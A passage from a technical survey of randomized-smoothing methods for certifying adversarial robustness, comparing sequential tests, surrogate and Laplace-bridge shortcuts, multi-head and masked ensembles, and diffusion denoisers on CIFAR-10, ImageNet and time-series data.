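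Adaptive sampling helps the ensemble slightly more than the single network, even without K-consensus. At r = 0.25, 1.8% of images reached the last stage with one network and 0.6% with ten. This is a difference of six images out of 500, so its exact size is uncertain. Averaging moves p_A away from the threshold on many images, so they need fewer samples.

### Testing after every vote

CERTIFYADP checks the votes only four times and discards the earlier ones each time. With a confidence sequence, a procedure can keep every vote, check the bound after each vote or batch, and stop at any point. This works because a confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each number of votes, that all hold at once with the stated confidence.

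One way to build such a sequence is to extend the Bonferroni idea to an unlimited number of checks, giving each successive check a smaller share of α so that the shares never add up to more than α. Another way is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the claim to refute is that p_A is at most 0.841, the threshold for r = σ. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each vote will go to class A, at odds that would be fair if p_A were exactly 0.841. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A stake of 1,000 therefore refutes the claim at a failure probability of 0.001, no matter when the gambler reaches it.

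For example, the gambler might multiply the stake by 0.98/0.841 after each vote for the majority class, and by 0.02/0.159 after each vote for another class. Then 46 unanimous votes are enough, whereas CERTIFYADP's first stage always draws 100. Each dissenting vote requires about 14 more votes for the majority class to offset it. The failure probability needs no correction for the number of checks.

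*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) develops both kinds of sequence for certification and compares them with CERTIFYADP on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFYADP | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
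| Confidence sequence, divided α | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Betting needs between 1.7 and 3.7 times fewer copies than CERTIFYADP. Time per image falls less, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at r = 0.5 and from 0.23 to 0.17 seconds at r = 1.25. Voráček also derives a lower limit on the number of samples this kind of estimation requires and gives algorithms that match it, so there is limited room to reduce the count further through better statistics alone.

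The guarantee is as strong as CERTIFY's. It applies to each image separately and requires only independent votes from a fixed base classifier, so it holds unchanged for an ensemble. K-consensus can still reduce the number of networks run on each noisy copy. With an ensemble, each copy the test avoids saves several forward passes, so the saving in time should also be closer to the saving in copies. However, no experiment in this comparison used an ensemble.

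### RRISE: predicting the vote from the clean image

A sequential test still starts from scratch on each image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a surrogate network to predict the result of the vote in one forward pass on the clean image.

They run the base classifier on many noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its final part, using the vote shares as labels. At deployment, the surrogate returns a predicted class and an estimate, q_A, of that class's share of the vote.

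The estimate may be too high, so Park and colleagues correct it with conformal calibration, a way to turn past errors into a bound on future ones. They take M held-out images, sample noisy copies of each, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the vote share of the surrogate's predicted class. The gap between q_A and this bound shows how far the surrogate overestimated. They sort the M gaps and choose an offset δ that only a small fraction γ of them exceed. The reported radius is

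R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

If β is the failure probability of each Clopper–Pearson bound, then p_A is at least q_A − δ with probability at least 1 − β − γ. When q_A − δ is above one half, the surrogate and the smoothed classifier must predict the same class, because only one class can have more than half the votes. A user can therefore check this condition without sampling.

Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling while replacing up to 10,000 forward passes per image with one. The preparation takes as much computation as the method saves over about 100,000 images.

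This guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's. The probability 1 − β − γ is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. It need not hold for each image, and the guarantee could fail much more often for some kinds of image. The failures could also be concentrated among the images that receive a radius. If the total failure probability is 0.001 and 40% of images receive a radius, up to 0.25% of those radii could be false.

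The offset δ also limits the radius, because q_A cannot exceed 1. An offset of 0.05 caps the radius at 1.64σ, and an offset of 0.01 caps it at 2.33σ. Matching CERTIFY's maximum of 3.81σ would require an offset of about 0.00007.

The most serious gap is that nothing ensures the surrogate agrees with the smoothed classifier on an image that an attacker has already changed, because such an image is not a random draw from the calibration distribution. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball around the clean image, but the deployed system returns the answer of the surrogate, an ordinary network that runs on the image without noise. The system could take the radius from the surrogate and the answer from PREDICT, which uses a few noisy copies. This would need more than one forward pass per image, but far fewer than 10,000.

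RRISE could suit an ensemble well, because the surrogate would take one forward pass however many members it imitates. A multi-head network also packs an ensemble into one model, but it still needs the noisy copies. Labelling 50,000 training images with ten networks and 10,000 noisy copies of each image would take five billion forward passes. The surrogate would also save ten times as much compute on each later image as it would with one network, so the break-even point would stay near 100,000 images. Park and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether a single surrogate can predict an ensemble's votes closely enough to keep δ small, because the surrogate in them imitates one base classifier.

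### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: calculating the vote

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy copies with a calculation. Their method, LBS, has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how fast its internal features change with each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores, with a mean and variance that follow from a formula. The formula also adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
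3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class comes first, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no compute compared with running a network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-power computer, LBS certified an image with a compact network in 1.4 seconds, compared with 691 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

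The confidence bound in step 4 accounts for the randomness of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but the radius formula needs a lower bound on p_A, the real network's vote share under real noise. Drawing more lists would not reduce the difference between the Dirichlet vote share and p_A. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian one when the variance of the scores is small. Their theorem does not bound the error from treating the network as linear, and a noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28 at σ = 0.5, far outside the region where a linear approximation is plausible.

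The conversion can be very inaccurate even if the network is linear. Suppose there are two classes with clean scores of 1 and −1, and noise adds an independent normal error with variance v to each score. The table compares the true probability that the first class wins with the Laplace bridge formula's estimate.

| Variance v | True p_A | True radius | Laplace bridge p_A | Laplace bridge radius |
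|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.71σ | 0.89 | 1.24σ |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.14σ | 0.88 | 1.18σ |

As the noise grows, the true probability falls towards one half, but the Laplace bridge probability levels off at 0.88, the network's confidence on the clean image. A network that is confident on clean images can therefore receive a large radius no matter how badly noise disrupts its predictions.

Lin and colleagues' own results show the same problem. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

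| Method | Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | no noise | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary smoothing | noise | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| Betting sequence | noise | 63.6 | 40.9 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| LBS | no noise | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |

Lin and colleagues present the 81.1% as stronger robustness, but if both rows describe the same network, as the set-up suggests, LBS overstates the radius on about 80% of the test images, and those certificates are false for the smoothed classifier. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.841. Ordinary smoothing measures p_A directly, and with 100,000 votes it would miss only images whose p_A is less than about 0.004 above that threshold. It finds enough votes on 0.8% of images.

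LBS would be easy to apply to an ensemble, since the average of several linear approximations is also linear. Ten networks would need only ten clean forward passes and the corresponding gradients. The result would still be an estimate, not a certificate. It might help to choose which images are worth sampling, provided that the radius then comes from a valid test on real votes.

The betting sequence in the same table keeps the full guarantee. Its certified accuracy is within half a point of ordinary smoothing's at every radius shown, and it takes about an eighth of the time. On ImageNet, it takes 24.9 seconds per image instead of 123.5.

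## Getting the effect of an ensemble from one network

Adaptive sampling and K-consensus reduce the computation needed to certify an ensemble, but every member still has to be trained. A single network can also supply several predictions for the same noisy copy. It can have several output branches, process the copy through several masks, or classify the outputs of a denoiser that cleans the copy differently each time. Averaging or voting then reduces the variation that the predictions do not share. Separately trained networks already respond to the same noise with a correlation of about 0.82, which limits the gain, and predictions that share weights will probably be more correlated.

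### Five heads on one body

*On Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) splits a ResNet110 after the second of its three stages. The first two stages are shared and process each noisy copy once. Five heads follow, each with its own third stage and final classification layer, and the network averages their raw scores. CERTIFY applies to the network unchanged. The journal version, *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2025), calls the method SOME. The figures below come from the preprint, which calls it SPACTE.

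One ResNet110 uses 0.256 billion operations per image, the five-head network 0.594 billion, and five separate networks 1.280 billion. The shared body therefore does about two thirds of a full network's work and each head one third. The heads can still differ considerably, because the later layers are wider and each head has about 75% of a full network's parameters.

The training loss adds up a weighted cross-entropy for every head and a penalty on similar heads:

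L = (1/NK) · Σ_k ω_k · Σ_n ν_n,k−1 · CE(f_k(x_n + δ), y_n) + L_cos,

where N is the number of images in a training batch, K the number of heads, f_k the classifier formed by the body and head k, and δ the noise.

- ν is a weight for each image, and head k gets it from its neighbour, head k − 1. (Head 1 gets it from the last head, which closes the circle.) The neighbour computes its average loss on two noisy copies of the image. If this is below a threshold λ, the image counts fully, and otherwise its weight shrinks as the loss grows. With ten classes λ starts at 2.3, the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability. An image with a loss of 4 then has a weight of 0.17.
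- ω is a weight for each head. The head with the lowest loss gets 1 − ε and the others share ε equally. With the published settings, ε = 0.8 and five heads, every head gets 0.2, so this rule has no effect.
- L_cos penalizes overlap between the parameter vectors of any two heads and is zero when they are at right angles.

The last term only weakly guarantees diversity. Reordering the channels inside a head changes its parameter vector but not its output, so two heads can have orthogonal parameter vectors and still compute the same scores. The convolution weights of two randomly initialized heads are also nearly orthogonal before training.

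The table gives the ACR on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training. "Circular teaching" means the full loss above, and "ordinary training" means the usual classification loss.

| Base classifier | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| Five heads, ordinary training | 0.508 | 0.629 | 0.590 |
| Five networks, ordinary training | 0.530 | 0.634 | 0.601 |
| Five heads, circular teaching | 0.537 | 0.668 | 0.656 |
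| Five networks, circular teaching | 0.535 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

With ordinary training, the heads achieve 73%, 95% and 84% of the gain from five separate networks. Fang and colleagues do not measure how correlated the heads are, but the ACR allows a crude estimate. If averaging multiplied every radius by the factor from the two-class formula, the gains at σ = 0.25 would imply a correlation of about 0.65 between separate networks and 0.73 between heads. Sharing the body reduces the gain only a little, apparently because separate networks already respond to noise in much the same way.

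The gain from circular teaching is larger than the difference between heads and separate networks, and at the two higher noise levels it helps separate networks at least as much as it helps heads. Its benefit therefore seems to come from better training and to have little to do with the shared body. Part of it may also come from ACR's bias toward easy images, since the weights ν play down hard ones, much as Sun and colleagues did on purpose to inflate the ACR. With SmoothMix, a training method that blends images with adversarial versions of themselves, five heads raised the ACR at σ = 0.5 from 0.728 to 0.759, but accuracy at radius zero fell from 61.4% to 53.4%. With Gaussian training, accuracy at radius zero rose from 65.8% to 69.8%.

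Using multiple heads helps less when the base training is already strong. With Consistency training at σ = 0.5, the ACR is 0.708 for one network, 0.741 for an ensemble of five networks, and 0.745 for one network with five heads and circular teaching. At σ = 1.0, five Consistency heads with ordinary training scored slightly lower than one network, 0.774 against 0.778.

| Training method | Base classifier | Training, hours | Certification, seconds per image |
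|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | One network | 1.65 | 17.3 |
| Gaussian | Five networks | 8.25 | 91.3 |
| Gaussian | Five heads | 6.48 | 30.3 |
| Consistency | One network | 3.26 | 17.2 |
| Consistency | Five networks | 16.3 | 90.9 |
| Consistency | Five heads | 6.44 | 30.4 |

Certification with five heads on one network takes a third as long as with five networks, and less time than with two. By the variance formula, two networks would keep roughly 63% of the gain from five. Five heads keep more than that with no more compute. Circular teaching needs two noisy copies of every image. Consistency training already uses two, but Gaussian training does not, so the saving in training time is small for Gaussian training.

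A less favourable comparison uses 1,000 test images instead of 500. Five SmoothMix heads match ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.5 (ACR 0.753 against 0.754) and certify an image in 12.2 seconds instead of 78.5, but take slightly longer to train. At σ = 1.0, three SmoothAdv networks with Yang and colleagues' diversity training reach 0.868, against 0.818 for the heads, but take twice as long to certify. The same five-head configuration scored 0.870 on the 500 images. This 0.052 difference is larger than the configuration's reported gain over a single network (0.044), so methods that differ by this little cannot be reliably compared using ACRs from different test subsets.

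### One network behind several masks

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, get several predictions from one network by hiding different parts of a time series, which is a sequence of measurements such as sensor readings. Each mask sets about 10% of the time steps to zero, either scattered steps or whole stretches. During training, every series gets fresh noise and a fresh mask. For certification, they draw five masks once and reuse them for every noisy copy. The network runs on each copy under all five masks, and the averaged scores decide that copy's vote.

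They fix the masks to make the classifier deterministic, which they call a basic requirement of the certificate. But Cohen and colleagues' theorem also covers random base classifiers, so drawing new masks for every noisy copy would be just as valid.

Training takes as long as it does for one network, about a fifth of the time needed for five. Certification still needs five forward passes per noisy copy, as many as a five-network ensemble. When certification takes longer than training, the method therefore speeds up only the shorter step.

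To explain why masks help, Dong and colleagues use Horváth and colleagues' variance formula with masks in place of ensemble members. They then multiply the perturbation part of the variance by p², where p is the share of time steps that a mask keeps, because hidden time steps carry no noise into the network. With p = 0.9, this would remove another 19% of that part.

Averaging separate networks removes most of the variance that comes from the training seed, but five views through one network all come from the same seed. They share weights, so their clean parts should be highly correlated, and an image or series that the network gets wrong will mostly stay wrong.

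Hiding time steps removes signal as well as noise. In a strictly linear network, the margin is a weighted sum of the time steps. If the unmasked margin has variance 1, the margin behind one mask has variance p = 0.9. The covariance between two masks is p² = 0.81, because a time step contributes to both only if both keep it, so the correlation is 0.9. Averaging five masks gives a variance of 0.81 + 0.09/5 = 0.828. But the mean margin also falls to 0.9 of its old value, and 0.9/√0.828 is 0.99, so the radius is 1% smaller than with no masks. Adding more masks can at most restore the original radius. Any gain has to come from the network's nonlinearity or from the effect of masks on training.

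The results are mixed. The table gives the ACR of InceptionTime, a convolutional network, at σ = 0.4, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Data | One network | Five networks | Five scattered masks | Five contiguous masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 0.540 (60.4%) |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.776 (91.0%) |
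| CBF | 0.979 (100%) | 0.981 (100%) | 0.978 (99.9%) | 0.979 (100%) |
| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 0.874 (81.5%) |
| CricketY | 0.776 (83.6%) | 0.806 (82.8%) | 0.795 (80.5%) | 0.786 (80.5%) |
| CricketZ | 0.825 (83.1%) | 0.836 (84.6%) | 0.840 (83.8%) | 0.855 (83.8%) |

An ensemble of five networks improves the ACR on all six data sets. Masks match or beat the ensemble on three, do worse on two, and do much worse than even a single network on SyntheticControl. They also tend to lower accuracy where the ensemble raises it, as one would expect if the mistakes due to the seed remain. Dong and colleagues report that masks did worse than a single network on LSTM-FCN, which reads the series step by step, since one missing value can affect everything after it.

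The ACR is hard to trust here. On ChlorineConcentration at σ = 1.6, they report an ACR of 3.75 with an accuracy of 54.5%. With their 1,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at that noise level cannot exceed about 3.94, so an ACR that counts misclassified series as zero could not exceed 2.15. Their average must therefore include the radii of misclassified series. At that noise level, all three architectures and all four methods have accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1%, which suggests that the networks return the same class for almost every series. Such networks have very large radii but are useless as classifiers.

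The clearest result in favour of masks comes from an attack on the ChlorineConcentration classifiers. With σ = 0.4 and perturbations of length 0.25, the attack fooled the single network on 55% of series, the ensemble of five networks on 35%, and the masked networks on 24% to 26%. On CricketX, the same attack with perturbations of length 1.0 fooled the single network on 32% of series, the ensemble on 25%, and the masked networks on 33% and 39%.

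### Cleaning the same noisy copy many times

The strongest denoisers for denoised smoothing are diffusion models, networks trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 how to use one for certification. Their method picks the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, estimates the clean image in a single denoising step, and classifies the result. The method is deterministic for a given noisy copy, so repeating it gives the same answer.

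*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead removes the noise in ten smaller steps. Each step adds a little fresh randomness, so each run samples a different clean image that could plausibly have produced the noisy copy. The method cleans each copy 40 times, classifies the 40 results, and takes the majority label as that copy's single vote. CERTIFY then counts the votes as usual, and the certificate remains valid.

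Let q be the probability that one random cleaning of a given noisy copy leads to the correct class. With one cleaning per copy, p_A is the average of q over the copies. With many cleanings and an inner majority vote, a copy goes to the correct class whenever its q is above one half, so p_A becomes the share of such copies. The gain from the vote depends on the correlation between two cleanings of the same copy being right, which is Var(q)/(m(1 − m)), where m is the average of q. In each row below, a single cleaning gives a p_A of 0.70 and a radius of 0.52σ.

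| Values of q | Correlation | p_A with 40 cleanings | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every copy | 0 | 0.99 | 2.5σ |
| 0.8 on 80% of copies, 0.3 on the rest | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.84σ |
| 1 on 70% of copies, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52σ |

Voting removes the randomness that the denoiser adds, but it cannot help with copies where the smoothing noise has made the wrong class more plausible. Xiao and colleagues do not report the correlation for real images. Their experiments do show that the denoiser's randomness hurts accuracy, since taking more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote and raised it with the vote, so part of the vote's gain only makes up for that loss.

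With the same diffusion model and classifier, 40 cleanings beat one-step denoising at nearly every radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 56.2% to 64.6%, though accuracy at radius zero fell from 88.0% to 87.6%. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, accuracy at r = 2.0 rose from 31.0% to 42.2%. With a weaker convolutional classifier, the gains at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.75 were larger, from 48% to 61% on ImageNet and from 37% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

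The method requires 400 denoiser passes and 40 classifier passes for every noisy copy. Even with only 10,000 copies, each ImageNet image takes four million denoiser passes.

### One step, many steps or no denoiser

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to act as both denoiser and classifier. They first train it without labels on pairs of copies of each image at two neighbouring noise levels, with the same noise pattern scaled to each level. The network learns to give the two copies similar internal representations and to keep different images apart. A further loss does the same for two standard augmentations of the clean image, and without it training tends to settle on trivial representations. They then fine-tune the network with labels, separately for each σ, using Consistency training.

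The result, called rRCM, needs one forward pass per noisy copy and doesn't average predictions across networks. Training is meant to directly reduce the variance of its single prediction, so correlation between ensemble members doesn't limit the gain.

Lei and colleagues timed the approaches on one graphics card, with 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image. The denoisers all feed a classifier with as many parameters as rRCM-B, the medium-sized version of Lei and colleagues' model. Certified accuracy is in percent.

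| Pipeline | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 3 min 52 s |
| Five steps, one cleaning | 76.6 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 22.2 | 17.0 | 17 min 8 s |
| Five steps, vote of five | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 52 min 20 s |
| rRCM-B | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 6 s |

Voting over five cleanings gained 7.6 points at r = 0.5 but almost nothing at r = 1.0, where it stayed below one-step denoising. DensePure therefore seems to need many more cleanings to get most of its benefit at larger radii. If time grows with the number of passes, the full setting of 40 cleanings with ten steps would take more than ten hours per image on this card.

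### Where single models stand against the older ensembles

For CIFAR-10, the table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius over noise levels and, for the first two rows, over training methods.

| CIFAR-10 | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate networks (Horváth) | 83.4 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Five heads (Fang) | 83.4 | 71.6 | 62.6 | 52.2 | 40.0 |
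| One-step denoising, as Xiao ran it | 88.0 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure, 40 cleanings | 87.6 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| rRCM-B | 83.6 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |

Up to r = 0.5, the best result comes from a diffusion pipeline. From r = 0.75 on, ensembles of small networks remain competitive. Liu, Hoang and colleagues' mixture of one AdvMacer and two SmoothAdv networks reaches 42.2% at r = 1.0, higher than any result in the table. At every radius, the multi-head network is either ahead of the ten networks or within a fraction of a point of them, and it should need about a quarter of the computation to run. The diffusion pipelines also have an advantage unrelated to their design, since Xiao and colleagues' classifier was trained on a much larger set of photographs before training on CIFAR-10. With test sets of 500 images, differences of one or two points are uncertain.

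On ImageNet, the older ensembles are far behind.

| ImageNet | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles (Horváth) | 65.6 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 |
| One-step denoising, large classifier | 82.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| DensePure, large classifier | 84.0 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

Most of that lead comes from the classifier. At r = 1.0, one-step denoising certifies 59.8% with a large classifier that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly, and 41.4% with the smaller classifier that Lei and colleagues use, which labels 81.4% correctly. That 18-point difference is larger than any gain from averaging on ImageNet in these papers. It also determines whether one-step denoising or rRCM certifies more, so rRCM's average lead of 5.3 points in Lei and colleagues' comparison holds only for classifiers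 of similar size. Their comparison dates from January 2025, and newer pipelines may have passed these figures.

The extra compute that averaging needs can instead go to a larger single model. With 100,000 copies per image, the deeper rRCM takes 1 minute 41 seconds, about twice the 53 seconds for rRCM-B, and certifies 51.2% at r = 1.0 instead of 45.6%, a gain of 5.6 points. At r = 2.0 it gains 4.6 points, while Horváth and colleagues gained 3.8 points by averaging three ResNet50s with Gaussian training, which took three times as long as using one.

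### Ensembles of the new pipelines

Averaging can be combined with these stronger models. Horváth and colleagues' ensembles of four denoisers gained a lot, but from a weak starting point. Xiao and colleagues vote over one denoiser and one classifier, and Lei and colleagues run one network at a time, so their results do not show how much several different diffusion models, or several rRCMs from different seeds, would add.

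One experiment that should take little extra compute is to put several classifiers behind the same denoiser. One-step denoising takes 232 seconds per image, while rRCM-B, with as many parameters as the classifier, takes 6. If the classifier runs at about that speed, the denoiser uses some 97% of the time, and nine more classifiers would add less than a quarter to the total. This arrangement is a multi-head network with a very large shared body, and it has the same weakness in a stronger form. All ten classifiers would see the same cleaned image, so when the denoiser turns a cat into a dog, they would all vote "dog". Averaging could only remove the classifiers' own disagreements, and the experiment would have to measure how much of the remaining error those cause.
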